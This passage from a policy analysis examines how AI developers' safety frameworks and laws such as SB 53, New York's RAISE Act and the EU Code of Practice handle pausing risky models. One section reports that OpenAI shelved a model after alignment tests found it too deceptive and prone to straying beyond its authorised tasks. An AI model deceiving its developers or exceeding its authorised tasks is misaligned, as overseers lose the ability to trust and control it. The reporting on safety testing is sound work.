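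This shows that a company can keep a halt rule, act on it at least in part and still compete. It does not refute Karnofsky's fear of a pause lasting years, because he was thinking of the time needed to protect model weights from states. OpenAI's framework had not specified what counted as adequate protection at the Critical level, and OpenAI decided this for itself. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether it quickly met a demanding standard or chose an easy one.

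Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the episode a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. Days earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its August Risk Report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. The companies reached different decisions about different dangers, and the RSP no longer covers the one that slowed OpenAI.

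### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was too deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

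The decision appears to have rested on these internal standards rather than on the halt rule, which depends on what a model can do. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. The Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for alignment tests, but it requires OpenAI to assess misalignment risk in any High or Critical model and to withhold the model if its safeguards are not sufficient. To show that they are sufficient, OpenAI can rely on the model's good behaviour, on monitoring, or on limits to the model's access.

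In August, OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, under an approach that goes beyond the existing framework. This is the most likely basis for the decision, though OpenAI has not tied the decision to a published clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also makes alignment testing part of its process for using models internally.

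Like Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, this was a costly choice that no specific public rule clearly required. Both cases suggest that a company's written thresholds are a poor guide to when it will hold back a model. They also show why relying on such choices is a weak safeguard, since outsiders could not have predicted either one and would have had no rule to cite if the company had gone ahead.

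### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

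The law covers smaller disasters than the RSP, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it lets each developer choose its own thresholds and protections, and does not require a pause when a threshold is reached.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain information broadly similar to what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to report. OpenAI and Google may therefore already be writing comparable assessments, but these mostly go to officials, while Anthropic publishes its own.

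New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties take effect in January 2027.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to pause. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must reduce them before continuing and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

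The Code has each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it is much less specific than version 2.2's rule on ASL-3 security. But it is stricter than version 3.4 in one respect, because a company must judge a model's risk acceptable by those criteria before proceeding. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic's executives proceed with a high-risk model if they think its benefits justify the risk. Anthropic rated every risk low in its August report, so this difference has not yet mattered.

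### Does the law bind Anthropic to the RSP?

None of these laws makes the RSP itself binding. Anthropic writes that it addresses the new requirements through public documentation that includes its Frontier Compliance Framework, so that framework is the document California can hold it to. Neither Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 nor Williams and Freund's analysis mentions a duty to pause in the framework, even though Williams and Freund discuss whether Anthropic might still pause. SB 53 does not require such a duty, and any obligations Anthropic has under the EU Code come from the Code rather than from the RSP.

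Under its equivalent legal framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further measures have reduced the risk enough. The company may approve continued development and internal use where the risk is acceptable. But the legal framework does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level.

A company is legally safer if it keeps its most ambitious promises out of the document that a regulator enforces. If Anthropic had used version 2.2 as its framework under SB 53, the pause rule would have been legally enforceable from January 2026. Anthropic could still have removed the rule in February, but the law would have required it to publish the change and its reasons. The GovAI post argues that separate compliance frameworks are unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one. But a company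 whose only framework is legally enforceable has a reason to word it cautiously, and Google's contains many recommendations and few firm promises.

SB 53 may still affect the RSP indirectly because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition could apply to a Risk Report even though the promise to publish one is voluntary.

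### Was government action slow?

In February 2026, Anthropic complained that governments were slow to act. That was fair at the time, although California, New York and the EU had already acted. Within four months, the US federal government had intervened more forcefully than one would have expected from Anthropic's argument.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the US government's recent actions amount to a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI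 also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These events weaken the claim that the US government would not act, and they are relevant to the collective action argument for dropping the pause. If the government can make one leading American developer withdraw its models and persuade another to limit a release, it could in principle require all leading American developers to wait for adequate safeguards. That would remove much of the advantage a careless American rival could gain from Anthropic's restraint, though it would not stop developers in other countries.

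But Anthropic had asked for a different kind of regulation, with requirements that increase with the level of risk and outside bodies that check whether developers meet them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not disclose information about its framework. Without that information, developers cannot plan their safeguards around the framework's criteria, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently.

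Access before release also comes too late to prevent the theft of an unreleased model, the danger that version 2.2's pause rule addressed. A company can use a model to speed up its own research for months before offering it to customers, and the 30-day window does not by itself require the company to secure the weights during those months.
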